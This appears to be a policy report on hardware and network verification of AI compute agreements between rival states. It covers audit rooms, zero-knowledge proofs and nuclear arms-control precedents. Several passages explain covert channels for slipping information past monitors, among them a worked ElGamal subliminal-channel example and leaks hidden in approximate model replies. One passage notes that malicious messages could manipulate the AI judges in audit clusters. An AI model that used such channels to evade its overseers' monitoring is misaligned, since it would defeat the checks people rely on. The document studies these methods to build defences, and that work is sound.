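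The AI chips might also smuggle information past the tap in parts of a packet that nobody normally reads, such as randomly chosen connection numbers. Cankaya and colleagues add a device called an active warden, which overwrites those fields and sends packets on a fixed schedule. The new values must be unpredictable, or outsiders could hijack connections. But if one side chose the values alone, it could use them to send messages. Both sides therefore contribute random numbers, as they did with the sealed envelopes for choosing chips to inspect, and can then confirm that the warden used the agreed values.

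### The audit room

Later, B picks a random set of hashes and sends the list to an audit room inside A's data centre. A must supply the matching traffic, the model's weights and the settings needed to repeat the calculation. The room contains at least three small computer clusters with different hardware and software. A trusts one, B trusts another and a third party trusts the third.

Splitters give each cluster the same inputs. Each cluster checks that A's data match the hashes, runs the request again and compares the reply with the recorded one. It then applies the agreed rules, such as a list of permitted models. If the clusters agree, a short verdict leaves the room, and both states receive a copy. When nothing is wrong, the verdict only needs to contain the hashes that the clusters checked.

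If A cannot produce data that match a hash, it fails the audit. If the repeated calculation gives a different reply, A may have misreported its work or a technical fault may have occurred. If the clusters produce different results, nothing leaves the room and the parties have to find out why.

Repeating the work of a large model requires fast AI chips, which B may not be able to trust even in its own cluster. Cankaya suggests that B's small trusted computer send the work to an untrusted AI chip but withhold the reply that A recorded. The trusted computer then compares the chip's output with that reply. The chip cannot fake a match because it never receives the recorded reply.

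| Part | Who relies on it | What protects the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Optical splitters and one-way links | Both | Inspection by both sides; no electronics that process data |
| Hashing tap | B, for a complete record | A's copy of everything the tap sends |
| Re-timing equipment | A, to remove hidden signals | The copy returned to B's tap |
| Random numbers for the warden | Both | Contributions from both sides, committed in advance |
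| A's audit cluster | A, to block any extra disclosure | B's cluster must agree to the verdict |
| B's audit cluster | B, for a true verdict | A's cluster must agree before anything leaves |

The sampling formula used for chips also applies to audits. Cankaya estimates that a fleet of 200,000 chips would handle 17 billion requests a day, but if A misreported 0.1 per cent of its records, 3,000 random checks would give B a 95 per cent chance of catching it.

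### Repeating a calculation exactly

An audit can only use an exact comparison if the second run reproduces the first bit for bit. AI chips round numbers after each step, so the order of additions can change the answer. In arithmetic with three significant digits, adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because each 0.4 is rounded away. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. The order on an AI chip depends on things like the software version and how many requests the chip handles together.

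If B accepts approximate matches, A can choose among several acceptable replies and hide information in the choice. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that A could hide about 0.1 bits in each token (a word or part of a word). With 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens a second, A could leak 40 million bits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is the worst case, in which A controls every reply, but the leak is far larger than the others that Cankaya and colleagues expect to remain.

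Exact repetition seems achievable for running models. Cankaya (2026) reports in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that two common programs for running models gave repeatable results when the auditor had the right information, except in operations whose order depends on which part of the chip finishes first. He also reproduced results from several kinds of Nvidia chip entirely in software, so the audit room would not need the same hardware as A. The emulator is a proof of concept, and he has not optimised it for speed.

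One reader of the draft architecture objected that a single unrepeatable software component would ruin an audit. The reader argued that operators would have to freeze or keep retesting everything, and that serious work would move to unmonitored chips. Cankaya answered that repeatable results are already normal when running models (inference), and that DeepSeek had made inference on its V4 model fully repeatable. The reader accepted this for inference but not for training, where each step depends on all the earlier ones. Cankaya would start with inference and rely on audits of finished models until methods for training are ready.

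### One-way links and air gaps

B's tap could contain a backdoor without endangering A's secrets if A controls every route out of the tap. This approach, containment, relies on securing the chip's surroundings. An air gap gives a device no outside connection. A one-way link, or data diode, lets data travel in only one direction. For the audit room, Cankaya proposes a transmitter with a laser but no light sensor, and a receiver with a sensor but no laser. A could add splitters to check for light travelling the wrong way.

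A flexHEG could even check its location under these conditions. Dalrymple suggests that satellites could continuously broadcast signed signals, which the device could receive through an antenna and use to work out its location without sending anything back. New rules could arrive over the same kind of one-way link, perhaps every ten minutes.

Information can also escape as radio waves, sound or changes in the current on a power line. Dalrymple suggests surrounding the device with electromagnetic and ultrasonic noise to drown out such signals. He thinks it should be physically possible to list every way of getting information out and block each one. Cankaya considers limiting hidden communication to less than a few kilobits a second much more achievable than eliminating it. Such a limit, like the daily limit on a guarantee processor's outgoing connection, would protect a large model but not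 a short key.

The audit room needs the strictest containment, because B's programmable computers there handle A's model weights and customers' messages. Even a leak of a few bits could matter. B's cluster might send B a signal by deliberately giving a wrong answer, because B would notice that the verdict was blocked. Cankaya counts one bit for each such fault, but the choice of which of 3,000 audits to spoil could carry about 11 more bits. The parties would need to agree on how many unexplained faults to allow before investigating.

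Containment alone doesn't prevent sabotage, but a tap that only receives a copy of the light cannot corrupt or stop A's work. The warden can, because the traffic passes through it.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof could make the audit room unnecessary. It would let A convince B that

*C*(*x*, *w*) = *y*

for some secret *w*, without revealing anything about *w* beyond what *x* and *y* already imply. Here *C* is the published structure of the model's calculation, *x* is the request and *y* is the reply. The secret *w* contains the weights and all the intermediate results. A publishes a commitment to its weights in advance, so it cannot use different ones for the proof. B can check the proof at home on a computer it trusts, and none of B's hardware ever handles A's weights.

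Checking a proof takes little computation, but producing one is the bottleneck, according to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026). Proving times have fallen quickly. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), producing proofs took 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model, and checking the proof for a 1,024-token request took about 17 seconds. By Anthropic's account in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), an earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, while FlashProve needs about nine seconds.

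A second system appeared the same month. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) tested it on a model with 32 billion parameters. Proving 4,096 tokens took 92.5 seconds on one GPU and cost about 6.4 cents. The table also includes zkLLM, an older system that Cankaya used for his cost estimates. The three systems ran on different GPUs, so their speeds are only roughly comparable.

| System | Model tested | Tokens proved per second on one GPU | Hides the weights |
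|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 2.6 | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion parameters | 44 | No |
| FlashProve | 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion in use for each token | 110 | Yes |

An overhead of 72 times is tolerable because B needs proofs for only a sample of A's replies. Proving every reply would take too much compute. At FlashProve's speed, one H100 could prove about 9,000 requests of 1,024 tokens in a day, or three times the 3,000 in the earlier example. The proofs would therefore use a negligible share of the compute in a fleet of 200,000 chips.

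Matching the proof to A's ordinary work is a bigger difficulty. Both new systems prove calculations with whole numbers, whereas AI chips normally use rounded fractions. Solberg's whole-number version of the 32-billion-parameter model picked the same most likely next token as the original 86.3 per cent of the time. If A served its customers with the original, the recorded replies would often differ from the ones it could prove. A could serve the whole-number version and accept slightly worse results, or try to reproduce the chip's rounding inside the proof, which nobody has shown how to do efficiently.

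Each system has other limits. FlashProve handles only 1,024 tokens at a time and reveals the model's architecture. It does not cover replies in which the model picks words partly at random, as most chatbots do. Anthropic warns that the time taken to produce a proof might leak information about the weights. Sable handles random choices and longer texts, but its proofs gradually reveal the model. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal secret weights, so an audit of 3,000 requests a day would reveal them in about a week.

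The evidence for training is weaker. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) gives proving times for training language models, but it estimates them by adding up times from tests of individual operations, not by running a complete proof of a training run. Any proof also covers only the work that A chose to declare, so B would still need taps, or something like them, to know that the declared work accounts for everything that left the building.

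### What the design demands of the building

Cankaya's design requires access to the data centre instead of a trusted chip. He assumes that someone continuously monitors who enters the building, which machines they touch, how the taps are wired and whether the servers emit suspicious radio or sound. He does not expect seals or other tamper evidence to replace this monitoring soon. States may accept it in commercial data centres but refuse it in military ones, which may worry their rivals most.

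An audit room in every data centre keeps A's data inside the building, but each room is another place where B might obtain secrets. With fewer rooms, A would have to send its most sensitive data between buildings.

Taps on the outside links record requests and replies, but not the much heavier traffic among the AI chips. A could therefore secretly run something inside the monitored group and send out only a tiny result, such as a password or the answer to a yes-or-no question. Cankaya and colleagues accept that their device cannot prevent this. Taps on the internal links would help, but to handle that much traffic they would probably have to record it only at random moments.

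B could also adapt the timed memory test described earlier to check that no memory is free for hidden work. B would fill a machine's memory with random data and then demand randomly chosen pieces of it. Filling the working memory of a whole group of servers would take tens of minutes, and filling their solid-state drives would take hours. Researchers have so far run only early experiments with this on AI servers.

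Training across several data centres is harder to monitor, because the links between them carry enormous amounts of data over long distances. The taps also don't help if A has a data centre that B doesn't know about. Cankaya treats hidden data centres as a separate problem, to be solved mostly by political means. A flexHEG fitted to AI chips before they reached their owners would at least still be on the chips in a hidden data centre.

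The audit clusters are also large and complicated. They have to reassemble messages, run whole models and apply screening programs, possibly including AI systems that judge whether a reply broke the rules. A malicious message might manipulate these AI systems, and readers of the draft worried that frequent false alarms would lead B to ignore real ones. Each state needs to trust only its own cluster, but even that is hard because few countries can make all the chips for one. The neutral third party would probably have to buy some of its parts from one of the rivals' suppliers.

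There is little experimental evidence yet. Cankaya and colleagues have simulated their device in software at about 39 million bits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion. Other researchers have built wardens that work at the higher speed, but on programmable switches that a rival state would have little reason to trust. A small demonstration would probably need no more than a few engineers for several months, so this gap is easier to fill than most in the field.

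### Can rivals share a trusted device after all?

Petrie and Aarne are more optimistic about shared hardware. They would combine an open design and scans of sampled chips with either FPGAs or chips from several makers. In April 2025 they set a target of large-scale deployment by 2027. The target depends on retrofitting, because they estimate that new AI chips with a built-in flexHEG would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts development to displace older chips from leading AI work. Dalrymple also considers the concept feasible, but acknowledges unsolved problems in some of the six components he divides it into.

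Neither side of this disagreement expects rivals to trust an AI chip, and both want the trusted parts to be small. They disagree about whether a guarantee processor is small enough for rivals to trust. One that only adds up signed receipts might be, since it could use older chip technology that is easier to inspect. One that rechecks part of an AI chip's work is much closer to the kind of hardware Cankaya thinks rivals can't share. Inspection might miss a change to the dopants in either one, so a state that insists on certainty would have to side with Cankaya.

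But certainty about the chip is of limited use to a state that cannot get guards into the building. Cankaya's design can also only show that A broke a rule after the event, whereas a flexHEG with a tamper-responsive enclosure could prevent A from using the chips after it leaves the agreement. His design looks better for agreements about how companies run their models, provided that both states admit inspectors. Agreements that must keep working after a state leaves, or that cover sites inspectors rarely visit, need something closer to a flexHEG.

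The parties could also combine the two ideas. Each flexHEG could contain one guarantee processor from A and one from B, sign reports only when both processors agreed, and send everything out through a splitter. A would not have to trust B's processor to keep secrets, and B would not have to trust A's to count correctly. But in a data centre with 100,000 AI chips, A would have to contain 100,000 of B's processors, far more than if the parties used taps at the edge of the building.

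## Precedents: equipment that rivals both had to trust

Since the Cold War, nuclear powers have tried to agree on measuring equipment that one state could rely on inside another's territory. In their specialists' terms, the host "certifies" the equipment by confirming that it reveals nothing secret about the sites or weapons it measures, and the inspectors "authenticate" it by confirming that it works as specified and that nobody has modified it. In an AI agreement, A would be the host and B the inspector, so certification corresponds to A's assurance that the hardware has no backdoors, and authentication to B's assurance that it works correctly. Nuclear certification mostly concerns leaks, though, because a detector beside a warhead offers less opportunity for sabotage than a processor that can stop an AI chip.

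The UK Government's arms control verification programme instead uses "equipment authentication" for both tasks. Both parties must accept that the equipment matches an agreed specification, cannot acquire sensitive information and can perform only the agreed tasks.

The host worries that equipment brought by the inspectors could be used for spying, while the inspectors worry that equipment supplied by the host could give false readings. Specialists therefore want all source code open to inspection, every feature documented, and the equipment designed from the start to allow authentication. They also recommend "blind buys", in which ordinary parts are ordered without telling the seller what they are for, so that nobody knows which parts to tamper with.

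### Messages the host can read but not forge

Underground nuclear tests shake the ground, so a seismic station inside a country can help detect them. *Verification of Arms Control Treaties*, from Sandia National Laboratories, describes how engineers at the American weapons laboratory fielded an unattended station for this purpose in less than 18 months in the late 1970s. A host country that controlled the station's outgoing line could replace the recording of a test with a quiet one. Encrypting the data would prevent that, but then the host could not tell what else the station was sending.

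Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia, worked on a method that would satisfy both sides. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons 1985) gives an example in which each measurement is a 48-bit number. The station adds 16 zeros to the end and encrypts all 64 bits with a secret key. The host holds a second key, which can decrypt messages but not encrypt them. The host reads each message, checks that it contains only the expected data and passes the encrypted version on. The monitoring state decrypts it and looks for the zeros. If the host makes up an encrypted message, the chance that it decrypts to something ending in 16 zeros is 1 in 65,536, and the host cannot choose the measurement that comes with them.

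This works less well with a cipher that uses the same key for both operations. A host with that key could forge messages, so the monitoring state would have to withhold the key until each message had gone out. If a message was long, the host might let through a good deal of secret information before it could read the message.

### The hidden channel

Simmons found that a station could send hidden information even if the host read every message. For example, the monitoring state could secretly build the station with two encryption keys, chosen so that messages encrypted with either one decrypt to the same text. The station would use one key to signal a 0 and the other to signal a 1. The host would decrypt the message and find the text it expected. The monitoring state would encrypt that text with both keys, see which result matched the message it received, and learn one extra bit. Simmons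 called this a subliminal channel and showed that detecting it could be as hard as breaking the cipher.

In this early form of the channel, each hidden bit removed one bit of protection against forgery. If the station in the example hid ten bits in a message, the host's chance of forging a message would rise from 1 in 65,536 to 1 in 64.

*The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) describes the case that led Simmons to the idea of hiding information in signed messages. In 1978, the United States was considering a scheme that would let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. A device in each silo would send a signed answer that the Soviet Union could check and the United States could not forge. However, a device that hid ten bits could identify its silo, because ten bits can represent 1,024 different numbers.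 Simmons could at first hide only a couple of bits per message, but five messages would be enough. A Soviet planner who knew which silos were full could have aimed a first strike at them.

The historical details are less certain than the mathematics. ScienceBlogs' *Revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018) reports that Simmons's own history, written about 20 years later from notes he no longer fully understood, does not make clear how the original attack worked. A reader also doubted that the treaty Simmons mentioned limited Minuteman missiles. By Simmons's account, the United States dropped the scheme because of its cost, not the flaw.

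Anyone can check the later version of the channel, which hides information in a digital signature. In the signature method published by Taher ElGamal, a device has a secret key *u* and chooses a fresh random number *r* for each message *m*. It calculates *x* from *r*, then finds the number *y* for which

*m* = *ux* + *ry* (mod *p* − 1),

where *p* is a public prime number and "mod *p* − 1" means that only the remainder after division by *p* − 1 counts. The device sends *m*, *x* and *y*.

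Suppose *p* is 23, *u* is 7 and the message is 5, although real use would require far larger numbers. The device is supposed to choose *r* at random, but it uses 3 because 3 is the secret it wants to send. The remainder when 5³ is divided by 23 is 10, so *x* is 10. The device then needs 7 × 10 + 3*y* to leave a remainder of 5 when divided by 22, and *y* = 15 works because the total is 115. It sends 5, 10 and 15. The signature is valid, and the host has no reason to suspect that *r* wasn't random. A receiver who knows that *u* is 7 can solve the same equation for *r* and get 3.

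According to Simmons, such a channel in real signatures can potentially carry a couple of hundred bits. The receiver needs the device's signing key, but a state that supplied the device might well have kept a copy.

*The Newton Channel* (by Anderson, Vaudenay and colleagues) describes a second method, which doesn't require the signing key. The device keeps trying new values of *r* until the last ten bits of *x* spell out the hidden message, which takes about a thousand attempts on average. Each further bit doubles the work, so this method only suits short messages, but they would have been long enough to include a silo number.

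For a governance device, the danger depends on what B wants to steal. Suppose 100,000 guarantee processors in A's data centres each send one signed report a day, with 200 hidden bits in each. At that combined rate of 20 million bits a day, leaking a one-terabyte model would take about 1,100 years. But a single device could leak a 32-byte key in two reports. Removing the device's random choice closes the channel only if A can confirm that the choice is gone. Without the signing key, A can't check whether the device follows a fixed rule for deriving *r*, so it should insist on a signature method that allows only one valid signature for each message.

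Anderson and colleagues also examined critics' claim that the designers of the Digital Signature Algorithm, a US government standard, wanted to make hidden channels as wide as possible. A senior official of the National Security Agency had denied this, and the analysis supported him. ElGamal's original method has an additional channel that lets a device hide a lot of data while giving away only part of its key. The American standard removes that channel, though the two older ones remain. The critics could check the mathematics themselves, so they could settle the matter without relying on the official's word.

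### A key from each side

If only B's key authenticates a station's data, B might use a copy of the key to invent evidence of a nuclear test. If A denied the test, no other government could tell who was lying. Simmons's *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988) gives a solution in which the host (A), the monitoring state (B) and perhaps others each contribute a way of authenticating the data, and the system links them in a chain. Forging a record requires all of them to collude, and each needs to trust only the part it supplied. If A later published its key to cast doubt on an embarrassing record, the other parties' contributions would still authenticate it. None of the data has to be kept secret from anyone.

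Simmons called this a complete technical solution after nearly two decades of work. However, he assumed that the sensor produced correct data and that the parties could cheat only by forging, altering or replaying it. For governed chips, most of the difficulty is in making sure that assumption holds. If a trojan makes a guarantee processor count only half of the operations, a chain of valid signatures will still authenticate the wrong total.

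The solution also relies on keys staying secret inside equipment that a rival holds. Pierson and Robertson (2015) argue in a later Sandia report, *Authentication Without Secrets*, that protecting even a small secret is much harder than protecting the integrity of information that everyone may know. A party can protect public information by comparing many copies, so an attacker has to corrupt most of them. A secret key fails completely as soon as one copy leaks. They call systems that depend on such secrets brittle, and suggest identifying components by physical features that are hard to clone. This requires processing much more data, and they concluded that it would work only for some applications. Their argument favours designing a governance agreement to rely on as few secret keys as possible, and supports publishing the tables of public keys that Petrie and Aarne propose.

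### Information barriers

A test-ban station measures earthquakes and explosions, and the host can safely let others see those measurements. Measuring a warhead is harder because the raw reading is secret. An information barrier therefore measures the secret object but shows the inspectors only an agreed answer, such as yes or no.

From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked on such equipment in the Trilateral Initiative, so that the agency could verify plutonium the two countries had removed from their weapons programmes. Shea, who ran the agency's office for the project, explained in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* (2001) that the purpose of an inspection depends on its timing. Once a state has processed the plutonium until nothing about it reveals a weapon's design, inspectors can examine it fairly freely. Before that, they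 need a barrier that hides the design information from them.

The parties agreed to check three attributes: whether the container held plutonium, the plutonium's mix of isotopes and its mass. A gamma-ray detector can identify the isotopes by the energies of their rays. A neutron counter mainly measures plutonium-240, which emits far more neutrons than plutonium-239. If the counter finds 120 grams of plutonium-240, and the gamma rays show 6 grams of it for every 100 grams of plutonium-239, the container must also hold about 2,000 grams of plutonium-239. If the agreed minimum is 1,500 grams, the barrier displays "yes" and none of the measurements.

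*Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative*, published by VCDNP, a disarmament research centre in Vienna, describes what would have followed the first check. The material would travel under seal and monitoring to a conversion plant. Inspectors would verify it again before it entered a "black box", where it would be converted out of view into an unclassified form, and once more when it came out.

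The barrier that protected the host also hid the information inspectors would normally use to judge an instrument. They could test it only on unclassified samples, which might be very different from the plutonium in the containers. A rigged instrument could measure a small sample correctly and then show a pass for any sealed container. According to VCDNP, Shea named authentication of the instruments as one of the issues the project left unresolved.

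The project ended for political reasons before anyone could resolve this issue. In 2000, a conference of the states in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had called for the project's completion. But elections brought new leaders to power in both countries, and the incoming administrations chose, in Shea's words, to "call it a success, and walk away". Scientists kept working, and in 2009, 13 years after the work began, they demonstrated a prototype that combined the neutron counter, the gamma-ray detector and the barrier.

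### Choosing the instrument at random

Britain and Norway took up the same problem in 2007. Hoibraten (2011) describes their work as the first collaboration of its kind between a state with nuclear weapons and one without. The Non-Proliferation Treaty bars Britain from helping any non-nuclear-weapon state build a nuclear weapon and Norway from seeking such help, so they could not just agree to be more open. They jointly designed the hardware and software of their information barrier, and from the start they made it possible to authenticate.

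They also rehearsed inspections between two invented countries, "Torland", which had nuclear weapons, and "Luvania", which did not. In 2008 and 2009, Norway played Torland, and inspectors from Luvania followed the dismantling of a weapon. The weapon was a mock-up, so no real warhead design was at risk. In 2010, Britain played Torland and hosted a visit. UK Government (2012) slides on that exercise show that the inspectors asked for detailed information about the buildings, containers and transport, but the host gave only a limited amount. The host insisted on supplying and operating the equipment itself. In return, it accepted random selection and an inspection to confirm that the equipment was what it should be.

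Random selection makes tampering much easier to detect in these conditions. Suppose the host supplies ten supposedly identical instruments, and the inspectors randomly pick one for the measurement and take the other nine away to examine. If the inspectors can recognise an alteration, they will miss a single altered instrument only if they pick it for the measurement, a chance of 1 in 10. If the host has altered two or more, at least one must be among the nine, so the inspectors are certain to find one.

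The inspectors can't examine an instrument after using it, because it may hold a record of the secret measurement. The host wouldn't want to place an instrument next to a warhead after the inspectors had been alone with it. Each side therefore wants to be the last to handle the equipment in private. A would similarly object to B's laboratory receiving a guarantee processor that had read model weights. Erasing the keys would not be enough if the device could have stored some of the weights elsewhere.

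Authentication is still a research topic in arms control. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's page *Cybersecurity for Nuclear Arms Control Monitoring and Safeguards Projects* lists a January 2026 preprint on finding tampered radiation detectors by "differential fuzz testing", in which engineers feed many varied inputs to two devices and look for differences in their behaviour. The method suits detectors that nobody can take apart, but it could miss a change that responds only to a secret trigger, just as ordinary testing can miss a backdoor in a processor.

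### Reading Huawei's source code

Britain also spent years checking a foreign company's products. It sought only assurance that they had no backdoors, because British networks already contained equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms manufacturer. Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in England in 2010, by agreement with the British government. The company paid for the centre and employed its engineers, who held British security clearances and could read the source code. An oversight board later began reporting annually on whether the arrangement was working.

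The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016) concluded that the centre had provided assurance that any risks to national security had been "sufficiently mitigated". For 2017–18, the Oversight Board could give "only limited assurance" of this. It attributed the change to concerns "exposed through the proper functioning" of the checks, so closer examination had lowered confidence, as it should when the engineers find real problems.

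The most serious of these for a governance device was that the engineers could not routinely show that the source code they had read was the code running in British networks. A network runs binaries, the files of machine instructions that a compiler produces from source code. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority, wanted HCSEC to be able to build a binary from its own copy of the source code and routinely show that it was equivalent to the installed one, according to Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems*. This required Huawei's builds to be repeatable.

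Without that match, an engineer could read every line of the source code and find nothing wrong while the installed equipment ran different code. This could happen by accident if an untidy build process pulled in an old file or a different version of a library. The board also found that Huawei did not sufficiently control security-critical software from other companies. Some of that software was due to lose long-term support in 2020, after which flaws might go unrepaired.

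In its fifth report, published in March 2019, the HCSEC Oversight Board again gave only limited assurance, this time about whether all the risks "can be sufficiently mitigated long-term". Caixin Global's *Huawei Risks Come from Poor Design, Not State Interference, U.K. Watchdog Finds* (2019) reported that the problems lay in Huawei's engineering and that the British did not attribute them to the Chinese government.

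In a response published by Huawei (2019), its rotating chairman, Guo Ping, wrongly claimed that the report confirmed there were no backdoors in the company's equipment. The British had found poor engineering and had not blamed it on Beijing, but they could not reliably connect the source code to the installed software, so they could not rule out a backdoor in that software. Poor engineering also makes a deliberate flaw easier to disguise. Guo had a better argument when he pointed out that Huawei let outsiders read its code, since that access allowed them to discover the problem.

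Two years later, the HCSEC Oversight Board (2021) reported progress on matching binaries, managing vulnerabilities and replacing circuit boards that contained an outdated component. But the centre kept finding new problems, and the board saw no overall improvement during 2020 towards the software quality the NCSC expected. Huawei was quicker to fix known faults than to change how it produced software.

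The British government had already decided in July 2020 to remove Huawei's equipment from the country's 5G networks by the end of 2027. The immediate reason was American sanctions, which would force Huawei to replace some of its chips and suppliers. The NCSC judged that it could no longer be confident of managing the security of the new equipment. Nobody in Britain had examined the new parts, so ten years of reviewing Huawei's products could not show that those parts were secure.

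### What is different about AI chips

The equipment in the nuclear cases was much simpler than an AI chip. An information barrier compares a few measurements with agreed thresholds, whereas an AI chip contains tens of billions of transistors. A guarantee processor that only adds up signed receipts is closer to an information barrier, and Simmons's methods would apply to it almost directly. One that rechecks the AI chip's calculations is much less like anything rival states have tried to authenticate.

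An AI agreement would also involve far more devices. One plutonium instrument can measure many containers in turn, so it is practical to take nine others apart for inspection. A data centre with 100,000 governed chips needs all its devices at once, and the same ratio would require 900,000 more for examination. Those would cost $45 million if each were a separate $50 guarantee processor, or $27 billion if each included a $30,000 AI chip. Sampling a few hundred is affordable and works well against large-scale evasion, but it can't give inspectors the near-certainty about each device that they can have about a single instrument. Blind buying is also difficult at this scale, because a supplier will notice an order for 100,000 specialised parts.

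Nuclear specialists could work slowly because plutonium-239 takes about 24,000 years to lose half its radioactivity, so an instrument approved today would still measure the right thing in 30 years. Petrie and Aarne expect a new generation of AI chips to displace the old one within eight years of the start of development. If authentication took 13 years, as long as the Trilateral Initiative took to produce its prototype, the chips would be obsolete before the parties approved the device. This is another reason to keep the guarantee processor separate from the AI chip, since the parties could then reuse an approved design with several generations of chips.

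Firmware changes even faster, and Huawei's case gives an idea of how much work it takes to check. Suppose a centre needs three weeks to match one binary to its source code, and a company sells 40 products with four releases a year each. The centre would have 480 weeks of work a year, enough for about ten teams. Reproducible builds would reduce most of that work to an automatic comparison, but the company has to adopt them, and Huawei was still doing so in 2020. An agreement could make reproducible builds a condition for admitting any device.

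A warhead's design is a state secret, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty limits whom a nuclear power may tell. The secrets of an AI chip belong mostly to companies, which can sell a licence, accept compensation or publish part of a design, so governments have more room to bargain than Britain and Norway had. But an instrument measures only a few properties of a warhead over a short time, whereas a guarantee processor may have access to new model weights and customers' data every day for years, so leaks that would be negligible in a single measurement could add up.

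Huawei opened its code because it wanted to sell equipment in Britain, and the British government could stop buying if it was dissatisfied. A state that runs governed chips (A) is not selling anything to the rival that wants to check them (B). B could not count on a customer's leverage, so the agreement would have to give B the right to read source code, take samples and compare binaries, and give A the same rights over B's devices.

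## From technical findings to a judgement governments can act on

Even with full rights to read code and take samples, inspectors cannot prove that a device has no hidden function. At most they can report something like "we opened 299 chips and recognised no alterations". A government then has to decide whether that is enough to accept a device or stay in an agreement. The answer depends on what its rival could gain by cheating and would lose if caught.

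### How much detection is enough

Cryptographers traditionally planned either for opponents who follow the rules but learn what they can from the messages they receive, or for those who will do anything. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010) describes an opponent between these extremes, the covert adversary, who cheats but hopes not to get caught. Aumann and Lindell thought this model fitted much of business, politics and diplomacy.

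Protection can be measured by a deterrence factor, ε, between 0 and 1. If a cheat's method would succeed with probability *p*, the honest parties must have at least an ε × *p* chance of catching the cheat. With ε = 0.5, a method that would work 60 per cent of the time must carry at least a 30 per cent risk of being caught. The cheat may still succeed and learn the other side's secrets.

Tolerating that possibility makes protection much more efficient. In one of Aumann and Lindell's protocols, one party prepares several scrambled copies of a calculation, and the other opens all but one to check them and uses the last. Britain and Norway applied the same principle when they chose measuring instruments at random. With a matching precaution for the inputs, three copies give ε = 0.5 and ten give about 0.9.

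In *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, Cankaya turns the idea into a rule for treaties. Let *D* be the chance that B detects A's cheating, *L* what A loses if B does, and *G* what A expects to gain. Cheating does not pay if

*D* × *L* > *G*.

If A would gain 10 units by cheating and lose 40 if caught, B needs a detection chance above 25 per cent to deter it. This assumes that A keeps its gain even when caught. Under Aumann and Lindell's strictest definition, a caught cheat gains nothing, so B needs *D* × *L* to exceed (1 − *D*) × *G*, which lowers the threshold to 20 per cent. The difference matters more for large gains. If A would gain 100 units and lose 40, even certain detection would not deter it if it could keep the gain. If B could take the gain away, a detection chance above 71 per cent would be enough.

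No government knows its rival's *G* or *L* precisely, and A's loss depends on what B does after discovering a violation. Suppose B has an 80 per cent chance of noticing a violation, a 50 per cent chance of then proving who was responsible, and a 50 per cent chance of persuading its allies to act on the proof. A then faces only a 20 per cent chance of punishment, which is too low to deter it in the first example.

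B is more likely to catch A if A has to cheat repeatedly. If A cheats every month for two years, a 5 per cent monthly risk of detection adds up to about 71 per cent. But Cankaya points out that a state could build a replica of the verification system, test its attacks there in secret and use only those that worked reliably.

### Combining checks, and what they have in common

Several mediocre checks can be good in combination. Suppose chip inspections have a 50 per cent chance of catching a certain violation, power readings 40 per cent and B's intelligence agencies 30 per cent. If the three are independent, all miss it with probability 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21, so B has a 79 per cent chance of catching it.

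Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that A has a spy in B's government who sees the plans for all three checks and can help A evade them. B's overall chance of catching A falls to 0.6 × 0.79, or about 47 per cent, which is lower than B thought it had from chip inspections alone. Adding a fourth check that the spy could also see would help little, because B's chance could never exceed 60 per cent.

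Baker and colleagues propose six "largely independent" layers of verification: security features in AI chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They expect the first three to remain open to evasion until researchers make substantial progress, while the other three could provide some assurance with little preparation. But the layers share some weaknesses. A state could weaken both whistleblowing and interviews by frightening its engineers into silence, and one compromised supplier might provide parts for both the taps and the sensors. Before multiplying probabilities across layers, B should list the people, suppliers, keys and records that each check relies on, and look for any that appear more than once.

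### Ansari's standard, and two hard cases

Samar Ansari of the University of Chester argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that governance hardware should meet a standard of tamper evidence comparable to that of nuclear safeguards. Ansari starts from who might attack a device. Companies would mostly look for flaws in firmware and licence checks. Well-funded non-state groups might also measure a chip's power use to extract keys, or disturb its voltage. For both kinds of attacker, Ansari wants evasion to cost more than compliance.

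States can even edit a chip's circuits with a focused ion beam. But doing this to thousands of chips one at a time would be uneconomic even for a state, so Ansari requires only that such attacks leave evidence inspectors can find. This fits the deterrence condition well, because hiding a large training run would leave evidence on thousands of devices.

Ansari acknowledges that the more serious threat from states is a backdoor inserted during design or manufacture, which can spread through an entire production run. Seals and enclosures don't prevent this, so inspectors would still have to compare sampled chips with the reference design. Ansari adds that border guards can detect radioactive material but not AI chips, and that model weights, unlike uranium, can be copied.

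The standard is weaker when *a single undetected violation would be decisive*. B then needs to find the violation in time to stop it. If a forbidden training run takes 100 days, monthly inspections leave B at least two months to respond, while an inspection every six months might come after A had finished. Baker and colleagues estimate that the cost of most checks rises roughly in proportion to their speed, and that saving a few hours is pointless if governments need days to deliberate. Even frequent inspections cannot deal with the theft of a model, which is quick and irreversible, so the parties would still need enclosures that erase their keys, or would have to keep the model away from the devices.

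The other hard case is a backdoor that could disable every device at once. The state that planted it might use it only at the start of a war, when it would no longer care about getting caught. The threat of exposure might deter it from planting the backdoor but not from using it. So A has to find the backdoor beforehand or limit the damage it could do.

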